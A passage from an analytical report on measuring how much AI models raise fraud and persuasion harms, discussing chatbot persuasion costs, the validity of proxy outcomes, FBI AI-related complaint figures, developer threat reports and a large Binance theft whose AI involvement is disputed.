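If both methods lose the same share of their effect, the chatbot costs at least 48 times as much per voter, because a conversation costs more than $2 and showing someone a video costs five cents. Newer chatbots later beat a campaign video, about 20 points to 13.5, but that closes very little of the gap. The published range is best read as the lowest plausible price for early-2025 chatbots.

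Chatbots were also hard to scale. Of 8,253 people who saw an advert offering a dollar for a conversation, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, a campaign would have to show the advert to 130 million people, half of American adults, to gain about 57,000 votes, though that could decide a close election. The number of votes would rise sharply if the persuasion came from a chatbot that people already talked to regularly, so the hidden campaign is the more important case to test.

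### Checking a proxy against the real harm

Another limitation of fraud trials is that they measure a proxy outcome, such as installing a safe app, rather than the harm itself. A proxy is useful only if a model that raises it would also raise theft. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing proxies against one another. Evaluators would describe every task by features such as the expertise it needs, how long it takes and how easily someone could detect it, and use these to calculate how similar any two tasks are. They would then check whether uplift on a proxy predicts uplift on similar tasks that were not used to fit the prediction. The proposed pass mark is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25.

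R² compares the squared errors of the predictions with those from always guessing the average. At 0.25, the squared errors fall by a quarter, which reduces the typical error by only 13%. Suppose the true uplift ratios for a family of scams average 2.5 and typically differ from that by 1. A proxy that just passes would cut the typical error from 1 to 0.87. Such a proxy carries some information, but it would do little to help a developer decide whether a model is above or below a threshold of 3.

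The worked example in the paper's appendix requires a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and on the target, which is much weaker than the rule in the main text. A correlation of 0.25 corresponds to an R² of about 0.06, so using the proxy to predict uplift on the target reduces the typical error by about 3%. Correlation also ignores systematic error, so a proxy that always showed half of the true uplift would have a perfect correlation. The example estimates that a proxy with a similarity score of 0.78 has an 88% chance of passing, but the same formula gives 68% for a similarity of zero. Under the assumed numbers, even a proxy that has nothing in common with its target would probably pass. Vaccaro and colleagues present the example as an illustration that still needs testing, and evaluators should treat the stricter rule in the main text as a minimum.

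For fraud, evaluators could measure a series of acts, each a bigger commitment than the last. Participants might click a link, enter an invented password, install an app, risk $5 of a bonus and finally risk $100 of it. With perhaps thirty combinations of models and scam scripts, researchers could test how well results on the earlier acts predict uplift on the last one. If uplift in app installs did not predict uplift in risking $100, it would also be a poor proxy for uplift in lost savings.

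Even success would leave the last step, in which victims lose real money, untested. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to lose their savings, and taking money they plan to refund is not theft. Real fraud cases provide evidence of actual losses but have no control group. Police may learn who paid, but they rarely learn how many people the scammers approached, which of those people talked to a model, or what a human scammer would have achieved with the same people.

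A proxy can also predict the real outcome better in one arm than in the other, as with the Chinese borrowers whose promises to an AI caller were less reliable than promises to a person. Counting app installs might likewise overstate the AI's success, or understate it if people trust the model more than a person.

### What fraud records can show

Official statistics record real losses, which trials can't. The FBI's annual internet crime report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. It counted 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. These made up about 2% of the more than one million complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses.

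Both shares could be far from the truth. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the FBI said it might be undercounting, and victims who never suspected AI was involved have no reason to mention it. But the count covers complaints that referenced AI, which might include one from someone who lost money in a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI, even if the fraudsters never used it.

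The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The mix of crimes is a likelier explanation than uplift, because investment scams take large sums with or without a model. They accounted for 71% of AI-related losses ($632 million), but only 41% of losses overall ($8.6 billion, according to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre).

To estimate uplift from these records, an analyst would need to know how much the same criminals would have stolen without AI. AI added $43 million if they would have taken $850 million anyway, but almost $700 million if they would have taken only $200 million. The complaints the FBI received are consistent with either figure. The overall trend doesn't help much either, because reported losses rose by $4.3 billion in a year, and the $893 million would account for only about a fifth of that even if none of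 it would have been stolen without AI.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports describing accounts they caught misusing their models. These reports can show what attackers ask for, but the developer seldom learns whether a message reached anyone or whether the recipient paid. It also can't see misuse of other companies' models, and the attackers it catches may be more careless than those it misses. A rise in reported cases could come from more crime or from better detection.

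Wider reviews face the same shortage of data. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes AI use in scams as well documented but finds little systematic data on how common or severe it is. On political persuasion, AISI wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence of anyone using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. Insiders' accounts of scam compounds show that ChatGPT had become a daily tool there, but not how much less the compounds would steal without it.

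Field records could show uplift if they contained a comparison. A provider might ban some scam groups' accounts months before others, in an order unrelated to how successful the groups were, while investigators tracked the victims of both sets of groups. But banned groups could switch to another model within hours, and no provider should knowingly leave scammers online to create a control group. Accidental delays in enforcement would be a more acceptable source of evidence.

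### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises Binance's published account of the attack. In June an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. By September they had compromised another engineer through a fake job offer, hiding malicious code in an assignment for the second interview. They reached two more computers in October and began moving money on the 29th.

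The attackers used one of Binance's own internal AI tools while gaining access to the other engineers' computers. It is disputed whether they also used a model to find and deceive their targets. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts told Bloomberg they believed North Korean hackers might be doing so, because recent attacks had become more complex and precise. Despite the article's headline, nobody has confirmed this. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, has also said that AI is helping people who attack the industry, according to *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026).

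Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious activity in video calls, takes the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He considers the victim's AI tool the only new element. He said of the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the other steps, "None of it required a model".

Precision is weak evidence of AI, because a state-backed group with years of practice can be precise without it. Greig notes that the tactics resemble dozens of North Korean attacks over the past five years. But Segal's point doesn't rule out uplift either. A model can help by reducing the work that familiar steps take, and Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. If each attempt has a 1 in 58 chance of success, a group that could manage only 20 attempts a year by hand would have a 29% chance of getting in at least once, while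 one that used a model to make 58 would have a 64% chance. The figure of 20 is invented, but the example shows how AI could more than double the risk of a theft even if no single step of the theft required it.

Investigators would need to know how many people the group employed, how long it spent on each target and what it typed into any model. Even a full record of the break-in wouldn't contain most of that.

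The lure could also be embarrassing to report. As Segal points out, an employee who suspects that something went wrong has to admit to interviewing elsewhere on a company laptop. He has no information that this happened at Binance. But volunteers in a phishing trial lose nothing by reporting a suspicious email, so trials could miss the advantage an attacker gains from an embarrassing lure. A workplace trial could test this by comparing how often staff report a fake recruiter and a fake delivery notice.

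The theft was about seven times as large as all the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures for 2025, so any worldwide estimate of AI-assisted theft for 2026 will depend heavily on how its compilers classify this case.
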